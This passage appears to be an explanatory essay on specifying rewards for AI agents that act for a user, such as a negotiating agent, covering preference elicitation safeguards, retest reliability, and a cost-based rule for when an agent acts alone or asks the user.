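In their simulations, cautious robots largely avoided lava, even without a sensor designed to detect it. They did worse when a classifier first sorted every patch of ground into one of the three familiar types. With these classifications instead of raw sensor readings, the robots had more trouble inferring which rewards Alice might have meant and where to be uncertain about them.

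Caution would also make the robot avoid good things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold. And caution requires a safe default. The robot can stay where it is, but a negotiator that stays silent may lose the job offer.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes Alice has a true reward in mind and makes mistakes independently. If the sample negotiations influenced a user's labels, the agent would treat that influence as information about her goal. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these as evidence about the true reward. It also assumes that her answers are independent given that true reward. If she repeats her first answer from memory, the agent will count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

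### Comparing simpler safeguards

Designers can also improve specifications without running a full study:

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | Reveals answers that depend on the day, examples or format | Takes time, and memory can hide changes |
| Recording strength of preference | Separates clear cases from close calls | Her rating of strength may also depend on how designers ask |
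| Offering "no preference" | Avoids forcing her to invent an answer | She may use it to avoid a hard decision |
| Showing what the model inferred | Catches misunderstandings by the model | She may accept a plausible mistake |

Asking again is the most informative of these, as long as the designers change the examples and format. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating even a small subset of questions can be useful, which would reduce the cost that people usually object to.

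Recording how strong each preference is takes almost no effort. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. Designers could give slight preferences less weight and, if there is time to ask some questions again, repeat only the ones that produced slight preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that survey results change greatly when people can answer "I don't know". An agent would do better to offer two separate answers, "Either is fine" and "I can't decide". The first lets the agent pick the cheaper option, while the second is a reason to bring the decision back to the user.

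Only one of the four safeguards, showing the user what the model inferred, directly checks the model's interpretation. But people often accept wrong descriptions of their own choices, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed. It is safer to ask the user to label a few new cases before she sees the inference. The system can then show her two interpretations, without saying which it favours, and a case where they lead to different decisions, such as the $20 offer. The case helps because she can notice a wrong decision about $20 much more easily than a slightly wrong summary of her values.

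### How much evidence an agent needs

The right amount of evidence depends on what the agent could do with a mistaken specification. Suppose that the specification has a probability p of giving the right answer, that a wrong decision would cost the user D dollars more than the right one, and that interrupting her costs c. If she can give the right answer when asked, the agent should act alone only when

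(1 − p) × D < c.

If an interruption costs her $1 and a mistake about a $10 split costs $3, the agent needs to be more than 67 percent sure to act without asking. If a mistake in a salary negotiation costs $2,000, it needs to be more than 99.95 percent sure, far more than a few labels can justify. If she could undo that same mistake for $20, 95 percent would be enough, so reversibility can matter more than the size of the deal.

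A low user's share is a warning that p may be low wherever her personal taste matters, though the share and p are different quantities. According to Hung, the usual standard for reliability is 0.70 for research and 0.80 for decisions about an individual. Even a reliability of 0.80 wouldn't justify letting an agent accept a job on her behalf without checking.

One overall figure can also hide large differences between decisions. In Hung's study, reliability ranged from zero for some outcomes to 0.89 for human oversight. A designer should therefore set permissions by type of decision. An agent could reject insulting offers on its own and refer close decisions to the user. If she has no settled view, asking won't uncover one, but her informed answer still gives the agent permission for that decision.

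An agent can earn more freedom by starting with actions that the user can reverse. It might draft replies for a month while she edits or rejects them. Her corrections would show what she wants in real negotiations, but her approvals would be weaker evidence because she might not read the drafts carefully. The designers could check whether she does by occasionally showing her two drafts in random order, without marking the agent's choice.
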